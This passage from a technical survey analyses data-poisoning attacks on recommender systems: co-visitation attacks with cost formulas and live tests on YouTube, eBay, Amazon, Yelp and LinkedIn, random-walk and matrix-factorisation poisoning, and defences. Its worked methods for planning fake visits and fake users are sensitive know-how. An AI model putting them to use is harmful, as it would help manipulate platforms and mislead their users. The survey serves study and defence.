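Yang and Gong call an item an anchor if the attacker wants the target to appear on its list. Suppose the anchor is j, the target is t, and the attacker wants t among the top k items. The item now in k-th place is c. Each fake co-visit of j and t adds one to w(j, t), one to w(j) and one to w(t). After m of them, the target overtakes c under the product form if

(w(j, t) + m) / [(w(j) + m)(w(t) + m)] > w(j, c) / [(w(j) + m) w(c)]

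The factor (w(j) + m) appears on both sides and cancels, so the anchor's own popularity drops out. Writing s for w(j, c)/w(c), the share of c's visits that came with the anchor, and solving for m gives

m > (s × w(t) − w(j, t)) / (1 − s)

If the site has a popularity threshold, the attacker must also satisfy w(t) + m ≥ τ. The derivation assumes that genuine visitors add few co-visits during the attack.

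For the list on A's page, C is the item to beat. One of its three visitors also viewed A, so s = 1/3. T has one visit, which it doesn't share with A, so m must exceed 0.5 and one fake co-visit is enough. On B's page, s is 2/3 and the attacker needs three. A threshold of τ = 5 would raise the requirement on either page to four, because T starts with one visit. (It would also remove C and every other genuine item from the lists of so small a site.)

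The formula has an unexpected consequence for the choice of target. Take an anchor whose k-th listed item has 1,000 visits, 100 of them shared with the anchor, and a target that has never shared a visit with the anchor. Ignoring τ, the attacker needs this many fake co-visits:

| Target's existing visits | Product form | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 200 | 23 | 51 |
| 20,000 | 2,223 | 453 |

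Under the product form, a single co-visit puts an unvisited target at the top of the ranking, because all of the target's visits then came with the anchor. The threshold τ is the only real obstacle. A well-known target takes more fake co-visits to promote because nearly all of its genuine visits were made without the anchor, which lowers the share of its visits that came with the anchor. The square root penalises popularity less, so a new target needs more fake co-visits than under the product form and an established one needs fewer.

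The number of fake co-visits needed also rises steeply as s approaches 1, which happens when people rarely view the listed item without the anchor. With s = 0.9, the target with 200 visits would need 1,801 fake co-visits instead of 23.

### Choosing anchors on a budget

An attacker who can inject a limited number of fake co-visits has to decide which anchors to spend them on. A popular anchor exposes the target to more people but may cost more to attack. Yang and Gong measure the gain as the increase in the probability that a random visit to the site lands on a page with the target in its top k. They estimate the probability p(j) of a visit to item j as its share of all past visits. The attacker's problem is then

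maximise Σ a(j) × p(j), subject to Σ a(j) × m(j) ≤ M

where a(j) is 1 if the attacker chooses anchor j and 0 if not, m(j) is the cost from the formula above, and M is the budget. This is a knapsack problem, which Yang and Gong solve by linear programming. The solution comes close to taking the anchors in order of popularity per fake co-visit until the budget runs out.

Taken literally, the equations treat the anchors as independent, but they are not, because every visit to the target counts towards its popularity on all lists. This helps the attacker meet the threshold, since the visits injected for the first anchor may satisfy τ for all the others. But it also dilutes each anchor's share of the target's visits. If an attacker makes 100 separate co-visits with each of 200 anchors, the target has at least 20,000 visits, and each anchor accounts for at most 0.5% of them. Under the product form,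 the target can then overtake only items with an even smaller share. Sessions that combine the target with several anchors reduce the dilution, as when the fake user in the small example views both A and B.

Yang and Gong tested the method on a simulated site with 100,000 items, each with between 100 and 20,000 visits and a list of ten recommendations. The threshold was 500 visits, and the attacker had 5,000 fake co-visits to place a new item in the top five of other items' lists. Optimising the choice of anchors worked better than attacking the most popular items first or picking items at random. The pattern of links between items made little difference. But the gains from promotion were small in absolute terms. Yang and Gong plot them on a scale that ends at 0.2%, so the attack showed the target on at most about one visit in 500.

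### Three levels of knowledge

An attacker with high knowledge can calculate exactly how many false co-occurrences each attack needs. In the simulation, such an attacker succeeded against every anchor they chose. Yang and Gong regard this as an upper limit, since probably only an insider would know that much.

With medium knowledge, the attacker must estimate the threshold and the co-visit counts. The least popular item on any list gives an estimate of the threshold. Two items cannot share more visits than the less popular one has, so the smaller popularity is an upper limit on their co-visit count. (Yang and Gong print the larger popularity here, but with that limit their formula for the number of injected visits needed would rule out every attack.) This limit overstates the number needed, so the attacker injects visits gradually and stops when the target appears on the list.

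An attacker with low knowledge must also estimate popularity from visible features, such as the number of reviews, and correct the estimate by trial. The attacker halves the parameters of the estimate if the target appears on a list sooner than expected, and doubles them if it fails to appear. This attacker still achieved almost a third of the effect of a high-knowledge attacker. The figure depends on how well reviews predict visits, and Yang and Gong generated the review counts to have a correlation of 0.8 with visits. An attacker would learn less from the reviews on a site where the two are less closely related.

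### Tests on five live services

Few attacks in this literature have been tested on real services. Yang and Gong tested theirs on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted recommendation lists based on views because fake purchases would have cost money. On each service they picked 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote, and chose anchors from the same category or with similar keywords. They spent about a week estimating the missing quantities and three weeks attacking, from a single computer. They reported the attacks to the companies.

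| Service | Items collected | Places on the list | Result per promoted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | about 100,000 videos | 9 | on the lists of over 200 anchors |
| eBay | over 7,000 products | 5 | fewer anchors and a lower success rate than YouTube |
| Yelp | over 4,000 restaurants | 3 | on the lists of over 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | about 1,200 people | not stated | on about 15 more lists |

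On YouTube, Yang and Gong injected about 2,400 co-visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in three weeks. They chose anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views, and more than half of the attacks on individual anchors succeeded. The successful anchors for each promoted video had more than 600,000 past views in total, or about 3,000 each. This total measures potential exposure, but they did not count how many people later saw the promoted video or clicked on it.

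On YouTube, attacks on more popular anchor videos needed more fake co-visits, even though the anchor's popularity cancels out of the formula. Yang and Gong attribute this to the videos on a popular video's recommendation list, which tend to be popular too and share many more visits with it. Demoting a video, which works by raising other videos, needed more fake co-visits than promoting one.

They also tested YouTube's personal recommendations, using 25 accounts they had registered themselves to avoid affecting real people. Each account had watched up to 100 random videos and liked or subscribed to some of them. An attacker who knew only the likes and subscriptions could get a chosen video into the top ten recommendations for some accounts, and the proportion of accounts affected grew with the number of fake co-visits.

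The other services had features that made attacks harder. eBay gave much more weight to views by registered users, so Yang and Gong had to register ten accounts. Amazon showed a list based on views only for products with fewer than about five sales in a certain period, then switched to one based on purchases. Some successfully attacked anchors lost their view-based lists this way, and Yang and Gong left them out of the results. On Yelp, some listed restaurants seemed impossible to displace, perhaps because they had paid for their places or because Yelp also used other information.

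Yang and Gong presented these tests in February 2017, and the services may have changed since. In 2016, Google researchers had already described a deep-learning system for YouTube's personal recommendations, and Yang and Gong wrote that it was unclear whether their attack would work against it. The experiment on 25 accounts is therefore the weakest evidence about YouTube today. The tests on item lists show that simple co-visit counts mattered on five large sites at the time, but not whether any of those sites is still vulnerable.

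More recent evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe an attack they call "Ride Item's Coattails", in which false clicks link popular products to a low-quality one so that the site recommends the low-quality product. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Alibaba, call it a common form of fraud on Taobao in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, and describe groups of people who click the popular products and the target together. This is a promotion attack by false co-visits, and real sellers were benefiting from it several years after Yang and Gong's experiments. Such manipulation dates back to at least 2002, when somebody manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that the site showed a sex manual for gay men to people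 who viewed a well-known evangelist's spiritual guide.

### Hiding popularity and limiting co-visits

The difference between medium- and low-knowledge attacks suggests that sites could defend themselves by not publishing exact view counts. Yang and Gong simulated a site that shows only a range instead. With ranges 2,000 visits wide, the effect of a medium-knowledge attack fell by about 40%, to roughly that of a low-knowledge one.

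Popularity on the simulated site follows a power law, and about 95% of items have fewer than 2,000 visits. If the first range runs from 0 to 2,000, the site therefore withholds from visitors most of the information that the ranges were supposed to preserve. The 40% may also overstate the protection, because the simulated attacker guessed a random number within each range. An attacker who knew that most items lie near the bottom of the first range would guess better.

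Other defences limit the number of fake co-visits. None of the five services used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs, against repeated page visits. Yang and Gong recommend them for visitors who make too many requests in a short time, but acknowledge that programs or paid workers can solve them. A site can also look for sudden bursts of co-visits, and *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics* (2020) develops detection methods for such data.

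Limiting how much each registered user can add to any one pair changes the attack more fundamentally. If a site ignores anonymous visitors and counts each user's co-visit of a pair only once, the m in the cost formula becomes a number of accounts. An attacker can no longer reach it by repeatedly opening the same two pages on one computer.

### Why rules mined from ratings held up better

Ten years before the live tests, Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke (2007) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Robustness of collaborative recommendation based on association rule mining*. They found that a recommender based on Apriori was much more stable and robust under profile injection than a nearest-neighbour method and the other model-based methods they had studied. It could also match the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method.

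Both results can hold because the two recommenders count co-occurrence differently. Minimum support is a share of all users, so the number of fake users needed to reach it grows with the site. A 5% minimum requires 53 fake users on a site with 1,000 genuine users, and 52,632 on a site with a million. Yang and Gong's simulation uses a fixed threshold of 500 visits, which an attacker can reach as easily on a large site as on a small one.

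In a ratings matrix, each account has one row and can add at most one co-occurrence to any pair of items. But a view-based system may count every session of an anonymous visitor, which let Yang and Gong inject thousands of co-visits a day into YouTube. eBay gave more weight to registered users, so there they had to create accounts.

The attackers also have different goals. An attacker who injects profiles to promote an item across a whole site has to produce rules that apply to many people. Yang and Gong's attacker needs to change only a few hundred particular lists and can choose the easiest ones. A recommender can therefore resist site-wide promotion quite well while its least popular pages remain easy to manipulate.

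The threshold that makes Apriori robust by blocking false rules also blocks genuine ones. If the minimum is 5%, an item chosen by 2% of users can never appear in a rule, so the recommender cannot use a rule to suggest it to anybody. If an operator lowers the minimum for rare items to recommend more of the catalogue, attacks on those items need fewer fake users. The threshold also gives little protection against promoting an item that almost meets it. If 45 of 1,000 users have genuinely chosen both A and T, six fake users who choose both are enough to reach 5%.

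Sandvig and colleagues' comparison covers hand-designed attacks because it predates the use of optimisation to compute fake users. The minimum-support threshold applies to any attack, but Apriori's advantage might be smaller against one designed specifically for it.

### Where the family overlaps with others

Yang and Gong point out that the co-visitation score with Amazon's square-root correction equals the cosine similarity of two items' columns of view records. The item-based calculation on the small data set in the previous section therefore also describes an attack on co-visits, and the cost formula for the square-root form applies to both.

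When the data are star ratings, the user's own ratings cap an item-based prediction, but a co-visitation list has no such limit. The list also doesn't have to combine evidence from a person's whole history, because one strong pair of items is enough to put the target on a page.

Attacks on other recommender families also use co-occurrence. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the random, average, bandwagon and segment attacks as ways to make fake users more similar to real ones and to make the target item occur more often with selected items. Similarity matters most against a user-based neighbourhood method, while only co-occurrence affects a co-visitation system.

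*IndirectAD* applies the idea to recommenders that learn from the data instead of counting pairs. The attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the site's data and uses it to test which item would be easiest to promote to the intended audience. The attacker then puts this "trigger item" in the fake users' records with the target and optimises the rest of each record to promote both. The trigger item works much like an anchor, except that the attacker promotes it too.

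On Amazon book data, ten fake users (an attack size of 0.1%) raised the target's hit ratio for lists of 20 from zero to 1.14% on a matrix-factorisation recommender. The ratio rose to 0.76% on two recommenders built from autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reconstruct people's records. An attack that promoted the target directly reached at most 0.10% on any of the three. The reported percentages for this data set are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that the test covered about 1,050 users and that 1.14% was about 12 of them.

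On MovieLens, three fake users raised the hit ratio by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but the ratios without any attack differ by up to 0.6 points between the experiment's two sets of runs, so some of the gain may be due to chance. The Amazon data are better evidence that false co-occurrence works on learned models.

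## Random-walk graph methods: new paths to the target item

An association-rule method links two items only if somebody has chosen both. A graph method also follows indirect links. In the small data set, for example, a chain of shared items connects user 1 to user 5, and through user 5 to T. The attacker tries to add shorter chains that end at the target.

### The random walk with restart

The graph's nodes are users and items, and each edge is a rating that links a user to an item, weighted by its number of stars. A walk therefore alternates between users and items. At each step the walker either jumps back to the user it started from or follows an edge from its current node, choosing heavier edges more often. *Random Walks* (2020), a review of random-walk algorithms, credits the method to Pan and colleagues and describes its use for measuring how close each node is to a given one. The method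 is closely related to PageRank, which ranks web pages by how often a random surfer would land on them.

Fang and colleagues write the result as an equation:

p = (1 − a)Qp + ae

Here p lists the long-run share of time the walker spends at each node. At each step, the walker jumps back to the starting user with probability a, the restart probability. The list e has a 1 for the starting user and 0 for every other node, so the term ae accounts for these jumps. Each entry of the transition matrix Q is the probability of stepping from one node to another, which is the weight of the edge between them divided by the total weight of all edges at the node the walker is leaving. (The paper prints the transpose of the matrix the walk needs.) To solve the equation, the recommender starts from any set of probabilities and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until p stops changing.

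### A fake user in the small data set

A walker needs at least three steps to get from user 1 to a new item, so a three-step walk without restarts shows most of what happens. The walker first goes to A or B with equal probability. Two users chose A and three chose B, so the next step leads to user 2 with probability 0.417, to user 3 with probability 0.167, and otherwise back to user 1. A third of user 2's edges and half of user 3's lead to C, which gives C a probability of 0.222. T has a probability of 0 because no three-step path leads to it.

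A fake user who chose A, B and T adds a path to T. Three users have now chosen A and four have chosen B, so the walker reaches the fake user with probability 0.292 and goes on to T a third of the time. The fake user's edges to A and B also make the walker less likely to reach genuine users. The probability of reaching user 2 falls from 0.417 to 0.292, and the probability of reaching C falls by more than a quarter, even though the users who chose C have not changed their choices.

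| | C, three steps | T, three steps | C, full walk | T, full walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.222 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| One fake user | 0.160 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Two fake users | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.028 | 0.032 |

The last two columns show the solutions to the full equation with a = 0.3. These values are smaller because the walker spends most of its time at users and at A and B, but the order is the same. The attack takes two fake users, as it did against the user-based neighbourhood method.

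User 3 chose B and C. These fake users could not enter user 3's neighbourhood, however many there were, because their similarity to user 3 was too low. A random walk does not require that similarity, so walkers from user 3 can reach the fake users through B. But those walkers go from each fake user to A as often as to T, and A also has genuine support, so A stays at the top of user 3's list. A fake user promotes its fillers as well as the target to everyone who has not already chosen them.

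### Fillers bring walkers in and lead them away

In ordinary PageRank, an attacker's page is most effective when it links only to the target. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011) proved that any organised structure among the attacking pages weakens the attack, because links that lead elsewhere waste some of the attackers' influence. In a recommender, a fake user must also rate filler items. PageRank's surfer sometimes jumps to a random page, so even a page with no incoming links gets a few visits, but the recommender's walker jumps only to the starting user and can reach a fake user only through an item that the fake user has rated. Edges in this graph also run both ways, so every filler that leads walkers to the fake user also leads some of them away.

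With n fillers and equal weights, a walker leaves the fake user for the target with probability 1/(n + 1). If the fake user in the example also chose D, no additional three-step walkers from user 1 would reach it, and T's probability would fall from 0.097 to 0.073. If it dropped B instead, each walker that reached it would be more likely to move to T, but fewer would reach it, and T's probability would fall to 0.083. Let S be the probability that a walker reaches the fake user through its existing fillers. A new filler increases the target's probability only if it adds more than S/(n + 1) to S, which is slightly less than the existing fillers' average contribution. An attacker who adds the best fillers first will eventually find that the next one lowers the target's probability.

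Choosing a more popular filler item adds little to the total three-step traffic that the filler sends to a fake user, provided its raters are equally active. A best-seller with 500 genuine raters opens a path from all 500, but a walker who reaches it moves on to a given fake user only about once in 501 times. A popular filler therefore spreads the traffic thinly over many users, while an obscure one concentrates it on a few. A user sees the target only if it beats the tenth item on their list, so spreading the traffic thinly may produce no hits.

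The filler ratings have little effect on how many walkers reach the target. Suppose a fake user gives the target five stars and ten fillers an average of 3.6, and each filler has many other ratings. Raising all the fillers to five stars would attract 39% more walkers to the fake user but lower the share who continue to the target from 12% to 9%, for a net gain of under 4%. Lowering them all to one star would reduce the traffic to the target by about a quarter. Consistent with this, the random and average attacks, which differ only in their filler ratings, scored almost the same in the experiments of Fang and colleagues.

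Under this definition of the graph, even a one-star rating creates an edge that the random walk can follow. A fake user who gives a rival's product the lowest rating therefore opens a new path to it and can move it up other people's recommendation lists. An attacker who wants to demote an item has to promote its competitors instead, just as with implicit data.

### How far a false record reaches

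A path of L steps counts towards an item's score with weight a(1 − a)^L, because the walker must take all L steps without jumping back. Each detour through another item and another user adds two steps and multiplies the weight by (1 − a)², which is 0.49 at a = 0.3, the default in the experiments. The seven-step path from user 1 to T in the genuine data therefore has 0.24 times the weight of a three-step path, before allowing for the probability that the walker chooses each edge on the path. At a = 0.1 the ratio is 0.66, and at a = 0.7 it is 0.008.

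A high restart probability thus limits a fake user's influence mainly to people who share a filler item with it. Lowering it extends that influence to people several links away, but also makes the scores draw on much more of the genuine data. As the restart probability approaches zero, the starting user stops affecting the scores, and an item's score depends only on its total rating weight. Everyone is then recommended the items with the highest totals, except those they have already rated, so a few fake users cannot get an obscure item recommended.

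Fang and colleagues designed fake users for a recommender with a = 0.3 and tested them on recommenders with other values of a. The attack was strongest when the values matched. The researchers state that it was still much more effective than existing attacks at other values, but the results they cite for those attacks come from a recommender with a = 0.3, so they are not directly comparable.

### Computing the fillers

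Fang and colleagues' 2018 attack looks for the filler items that most promote the target on a given graph. It has the same outline as UNAttack, which Chen and colleagues published a year later for neighbourhood methods, but uses walk probabilities instead of similarities.

Like UNAttack, it uses a smooth ranking loss in place of the hit ratio. For each genuine user u who has not rated the target t,

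loss(u) = Σ g(p(u, i) − p(u, t)), over the items i in u's top-N list

where p(u, i) is the probability of item i in a walk from u, and g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/b)) is UNAttack's σ with an added width, b. The width, set to 0.01, controls how sharply g changes around a tie.

The attack then treats the new fake user's ratings as continuous weights w between zero and the maximum rating, and minimises

‖w‖² + λ × (the sum of loss(u) over all such users)

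The first term, the sum of the squared weights, keeps most of the weights small. This approximates the rule that each fake user may rate only a few items. The number λ, also 0.01, sets the balance between the two terms.

Projected gradient descent, the step-and-reset search that UNAttack also uses, does the minimising. The hard part is working out how a weight affects the walk, because changing one edge changes the probabilities at every node that the walker can reach. Differentiating the walk equation gives

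∂p/∂w = (1 − a)(∂Q/∂w)p + (1 − a)Q(∂p/∂w)

which has the same form as the original equation, so the attack can solve it by the same repeated substitution.

As in UNAttack, the n items with the largest weights become the fillers, their final ratings follow the average attack, and each fake user joins the graph before the search for the next one begins.

The loss has a weakness similar to UNAttack's. On MovieLens 100K, the items hold about 41% of the walk's probability, spread over 1,682 films, and a rough calculation puts the largest differences in probability between unrated films at a few thousandths. These differences are small compared with g's width of 0.01, so g is close to a straight line over that range. The loss therefore mostly rewards raising the target's probability, regardless of the target's rank. A smaller width might have produced more hits, but Fang and colleagues do not report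 trying one.

### Results when the attacker knows the algorithm

The table gives the hit ratio for lists of ten items, averaged over ten targets. Each fake user has ten filler items. The attacker knows the ratings, the algorithm and the restart probability. "Best rival" is the highest score among the random, average and bandwagon attacks and a version of Yang and Gong's co-visitation attack. Unpopular targets have at most five ratings.

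| | No attack | Best rival, 1% | Optimised, 1% | Best rival, 5% | Optimised, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, random targets | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 | 0.0052 | 0.0168 |
| MovieLens, unpopular targets | 0 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0027 | 0.0131 |
| Amazon video, random targets | 0.0019 | 0.0397 | 0.0625 | 0.2775 | 0.2966 |
| Amazon video, unpopular targets | 0.0001 | 0.0323 | 0.0576 | 0.2579 | 0.2845 |

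Knowing the algorithm helps in every row, but how much it helps depends on the data. On MovieLens, the optimised attack does more than twice as well as its best rival with 1% fake users and more than three times as well with 5%, but it reaches few extra people. Nine fake users gain the target about four extra viewers out of 943, and 47 gain it about 14. On the Amazon data, 51 fake users gain it more than 300 extra viewers out of 5,073.

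On the Amazon data, the optimised attack's lead over the average attack almost disappears at an attack size of 5%. The optimised attack gains about six viewers per fake user at every attack size from 0.5% to 5%, while the average attack's gain rises from 3.3 to 5.5 over the same range. A likely reason is that randomly chosen fillers leave many people with a single path to the target, which is often too weak, and that more fake users add second and third paths to the same people. An attacker who can create 250 accounts on such a site therefore gains little from knowing its algorithm. Fang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between the ten targets, so the remaining gap of 1.9 percentage points could be partly chance.

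According to the paper's abstract, the attack can get a target recommended to 580 times more users. This figure comes from the last row of the table, where 1% fake users raise the hit ratio from 0.0001 to 0.0576. The starting ratio of 0.0001 is half a user per target, and it is rounded. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00015, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150. The roughly 300-fold gain of a simple attack, described earlier, starts from the same rounded ratio. In absolute terms, unpopular targets gained slightly less than random ones, whose hit ratio rose by a factor of only 33.

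The optimised attack also places the target higher. With 3% fake users on MovieLens, it puts the target first on 0.24% of lists, while no rival attack does so on any list. It puts the target in the top five on 0.66% of lists, against 0.07% for the best rival. For lists of 20, it succeeds only about twice as often as the best rival. Fang and colleagues credit the ranking loss, but g is nearly linear on these data, so the target may simply have gained more probability overall.

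They also varied the number of fillers. On MovieLens, more fillers lowered the hit ratio, while on the Amazon data the hit ratio rose and then fluctuated. They had expected more fillers to help and left the question for future work. A possible explanation is that each added filler makes a random walk less likely to go from the fake user to the target. On MovieLens, a few films already connect a fake user to most of the site, so more fillers mainly lead walks away from the target. An Amazon item has only 4.5 ratings on average, so each new filler opens paths from people the fake user couldn't otherwise reach.

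### Are sparse data easier to attack?

Fang and colleagues conjecture that sparse data are easier to attack, and they base this on similarity between users. A random walk does not measure that similarity directly, so counting paths makes more sense.

If every user and item had the average number of ratings, a MovieLens user would have about 106 × 59 × 106, or 670,000, three-step paths to items, and an Amazon user would have about 9.6 × 4.5 × 9.6, or 420. One more path through a fake user is a far larger share of the Amazon user's total. The attack fails on MovieLens because genuine paths outnumber the false ones, even though the false paths reach nearly every user. Nine fake users with ten random fillers each together share nearly six ratings with the average MovieLens user, while 51 such fake users on the Amazon data together share fewer than one rating for every two users.

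In *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of density more systematically. They drew many sub-samples from three data sets, ran six hand-designed attacks on each, and used regression to relate the gain in hit ratio to six properties of the sample, which together explained more than 65% of the variation. Attacks tended to be weaker on denser samples and larger matrices, and stronger where there were more users per item. The Amazon matrix is about 35 times the size of the MovieLens one and has slightly fewer users per item, so on these results neither property would explain why it was more vulnerable, and density is the better explanation. But Deldjoo and colleagues tested user-based and item-based neighbourhood methods and matrix factorisation, not random walks.

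Patterns across whole data sets may not hold for individual users. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, compared users who had rated many items with users who had rated few. The active users were harder to influence on MovieLens, as the path count would suggest, but the less active users were harder to influence on Yelp. A user with few ratings has few genuine paths to compete with a false one, but also gives a fake user fewer items through which to connect.

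### Later tests

Researchers have studied attacks on random-walk recommenders much less since 2018. Fang and colleagues left tests on deployed graph recommenders to future work. The promotion attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly target recommenders that learn vectors, some of which also use a graph. *IndirectAD* and the transfer experiments of Xie and colleagues both target recommenders of this kind.

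*A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) includes a random walk among the recommenders it attacks, but it uses data from Epinions, a review site whose members could list the people they trusted. The attacker adds 150 fake accounts, about 5% of the network, which exchange trust links with one well-connected member and give every item one star. Walkers reach the fake accounts through that member, who therefore acts as a filler. The test measures the error in predicted ratings, not how many people's lists an attacker could change.

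*Target PageRank* (2026) examines whether adding exactly B edges can give a chosen set of nodes their target scores. One of its methods first adds the edges that it estimates would most reduce the remaining error, which resembles choosing fillers by weight. The paper also measures how relevant the added edges are, which is not part of the 2018 attack's objective. It mentions recommendation as an application of PageRank, but its experiments are on general networks.

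The main published objection to the 2018 attack, raised by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) in *Reverse Attack*, is that it needs the whole graph, which real sites often do not reveal. Their own attack collects the recommendations a site shows to ordinary visitors and uses them to infer which items the site treats as close to one another.

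## Latent-factor methods: moving the learned vectors

A latent-factor method compresses the whole matrix into short vectors, and every row, genuine or fake, helps to determine them. If a fake user changes an item's vector, that item's score can change for everyone, including people the fake user could not reach in a graph because no chain of shared items connects them.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation gives each user u a vector x(u) and each item i a vector y(i). It predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, written x(u)·y(i). Training looks for the vectors that minimise

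loss = Σ (r(u, i) − x(u)·y(i))² + λ × (Σ ‖x(u)‖² + Σ ‖y(i)‖²)

The first sum measures how badly the vectors reproduce the known ratings r(u, i). The second part, the regularisation, penalises long vectors so that the model does not build an extreme vector from two or three ratings. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

No formula gives the best user and item vectors together. But if the user vectors stay fixed, each item's best vector follows from one calculation:

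y(i) = [λI + Σ x(u)x(u)ᵀ]⁻¹ × Σ r(u, i) x(u)

Both sums cover the users who rated i. The outer product x(u)x(u)ᵀ is a square table containing the product of every pair of entries in x(u), and I is the identity matrix. Alternating minimisation computes all the item vectors this way, then holds them fixed while it computes the user vectors by the matching formula, and repeats both steps until the vectors converge.

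Implicit data require a different loss, because a model trained only on the ones could fit them by predicting 1 everywhere. Weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF) therefore treats blanks as zeros but gives them less weight than the ones.

### A side effect in the small data set

Two numbers per vector are enough to factorise the small data set. The scores below come from a factorisation that treats blanks as zeros, weights zeros and ones equally, and uses no regularisation.

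| | User 1: C | User 1: T | User 4: B | User 4: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.497 | −0.190 | 0.198 | 0.457 |
| One fake user | 0.237 | 0.162 | 0.072 | 0.381 |
| Two fake users | 0.153 | 0.523 | 0.250 | −0.284 |

The attack again takes two fake users to put T at the top of user 1's list. But it also affects user 4, who chose C and D and shares no items with the fake users. T was originally at the top of user 4's list because user 5 chose both D and T, but adding the two fake users moves T to the bottom.

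The model describes each item with only two numbers. Before the attack, one of them groups T with C and D. Afterwards it groups T with A, on the opposite side from C and D, so T's score falls for people who like those two items. T therefore enters one list but drops off another. Real models use longer vectors, but they also describe thousands of items.

### The two-level problem

The attacker cannot set the vectors directly. They choose the fake rows, the recommender trains on them, and only the trained model shows whether the attack worked. This makes two problems, one inside the other:

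choose the fake rows F to maximise goal(θ*), where θ* is the set of vectors that minimises the loss on the genuine rows and F together

The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the same formulation for poisoning trained models in general. Testing each candidate set of fake rows means training a model from scratch, so attackers instead use the gradient, which shows how the value of the attack's objective would change if each fake rating changed slightly.

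Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, derived an approximate gradient from the fact that training ends at a minimum, where the derivative of the loss with respect to each vector is zero. For item i, this condition is

λy(i) = Σ (r(u, i) − x(u)·y(i)) x(u) + Σ (w(f, i) − z(f)·y(i)) z(f)

The first sum covers the item's genuine raters. The second covers the fake users f who rated it, with ratings w(f, i) and vectors z(f). The condition must still hold after a small change in one fake rating. Keeping the user vectors fixed and collecting the terms in y(i) gives

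∂y(i)/∂w(f, i) = [λI + Σ x(u)x(u)ᵀ + Σ z(f)z(f)ᵀ]⁻¹ z(f)

Each rating an item already has adds an outer product to the matrix in brackets. This makes the matrix's inverse smaller, so the vectors of items with few ratings move furthest.

The effect is easiest to see when each vector is a single number. In this example, every user's number is fixed at 1, λ is 1, and ratings are centred so that 0 is average. An item's number is then the sum of its ratings divided by one more than their count. An item with one genuine rating of −1 starts at −0.50, and two fake ratings of +2 move it to +0.75. An item with 100 genuine ratings of −1 starts at −0.99, and the same two fake ratings move it only to −0.93. Raising it above zero would take more than 50 fake ratings of +2.

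In longer vectors, the move also has a direction, which depends on the fake user's vector z(f). A genuine user's score for the item changes by the product of the user's vector x(u) and the move, so it rises if x(u) points broadly the same way as the move and falls if it points broadly the opposite way. The model computes z(f) from the fake user's whole row, so the fillers affect which users see the target, even though the target's own rating moves its vector.

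### Three goals and their results

Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its parameters, and defined three goals for that attacker. An availability attack tries to make the recommender useless by maximising the total squared change in its predictions for unrated items. An integrity attack tries to raise or lower the predictions for chosen items by maximising a weighted sum of those predictions. A hybrid attack maximises a weighted sum of the first two goals. If the availability weight is negative, the attacker tries to change one item's predictions while disturbing the others as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

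Their method, projected gradient ascent, uses the same step-and-reset search as UNAttack but retrains the model before every step. It starts with random ratings of randomly chosen items.

The test used MovieLens data with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. It included users with at least 20 ratings and shifted the scale to run from −2 to 2. The target was a film with an average predicted rating of about 0.8. A demotion attack lowered this to about −0.3, presumably at the largest attack size plotted. On a five-star scale centred on three, that is a fall from about 3.8 stars to 2.7. With the light-trace goal, which limits changes to other predictions, the film fell only to about −0.1, a drop nearly a fifth smaller.

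They published their other results as charts. For the availability goal, gradient ascent caused the largest prediction error of the methods they compared, and adding the aim of demoting a film reduced that error slightly. A version that also imitates genuine users' ratings caused slightly less error, but both versions caused more error than fake users with random ratings.

Li and colleagues also attacked nuclear-norm minimisation, which fills in the rating matrix without fixing the length of the vectors in advance. It looks for a completed matrix X that minimises

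Σ (r(u, i) − X(u, i))² + 2λ‖X‖*

The nuclear norm ‖X‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each hidden factor contributes. Penalising it favours a matrix with few factors. Training with this penalty cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but the norm is not differentiable everywhere, so the attack needs a more elaborate version of the same derivation. This version is also slower to compute, and Li and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films.

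The results resembled those for alternating minimisation. This is unsurprising because the two formulations have the same best solution when their penalties match and the vectors are long enough. Switching between them is therefore unlikely to protect a recommender.

### From predicted ratings to top-N lists

None of the three goals measures whether anyone sees the target item. Squared change counts raising its predicted rating from 1.0 to 2.5 about 56 times as much as raising it from 4.1 to 4.3, even if only the smaller rise puts it on a recommendation list. An attacker who maximises squared change or the sum of predictions may direct most of the effort at users who will never see the item.

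Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, therefore used the ranking loss from their 2018 attack on random walks, with predicted ratings in place of walk probabilities. They kept its width b at 0.01, a value that had made the loss nearly a straight line for walk probabilities. But predicted ratings differ by tenths of a star or more, and at a gap of 0.1 stars the slope is only about one five-thousandth of its value at a tie. The loss therefore responds almost entirely to people for whom the target's predicted rating is within a few hundredths of a star of a listed item's. This focuses the attack on people whose lists the target almost reaches, but it gives the search little guidance when the target is far from everyone's list.

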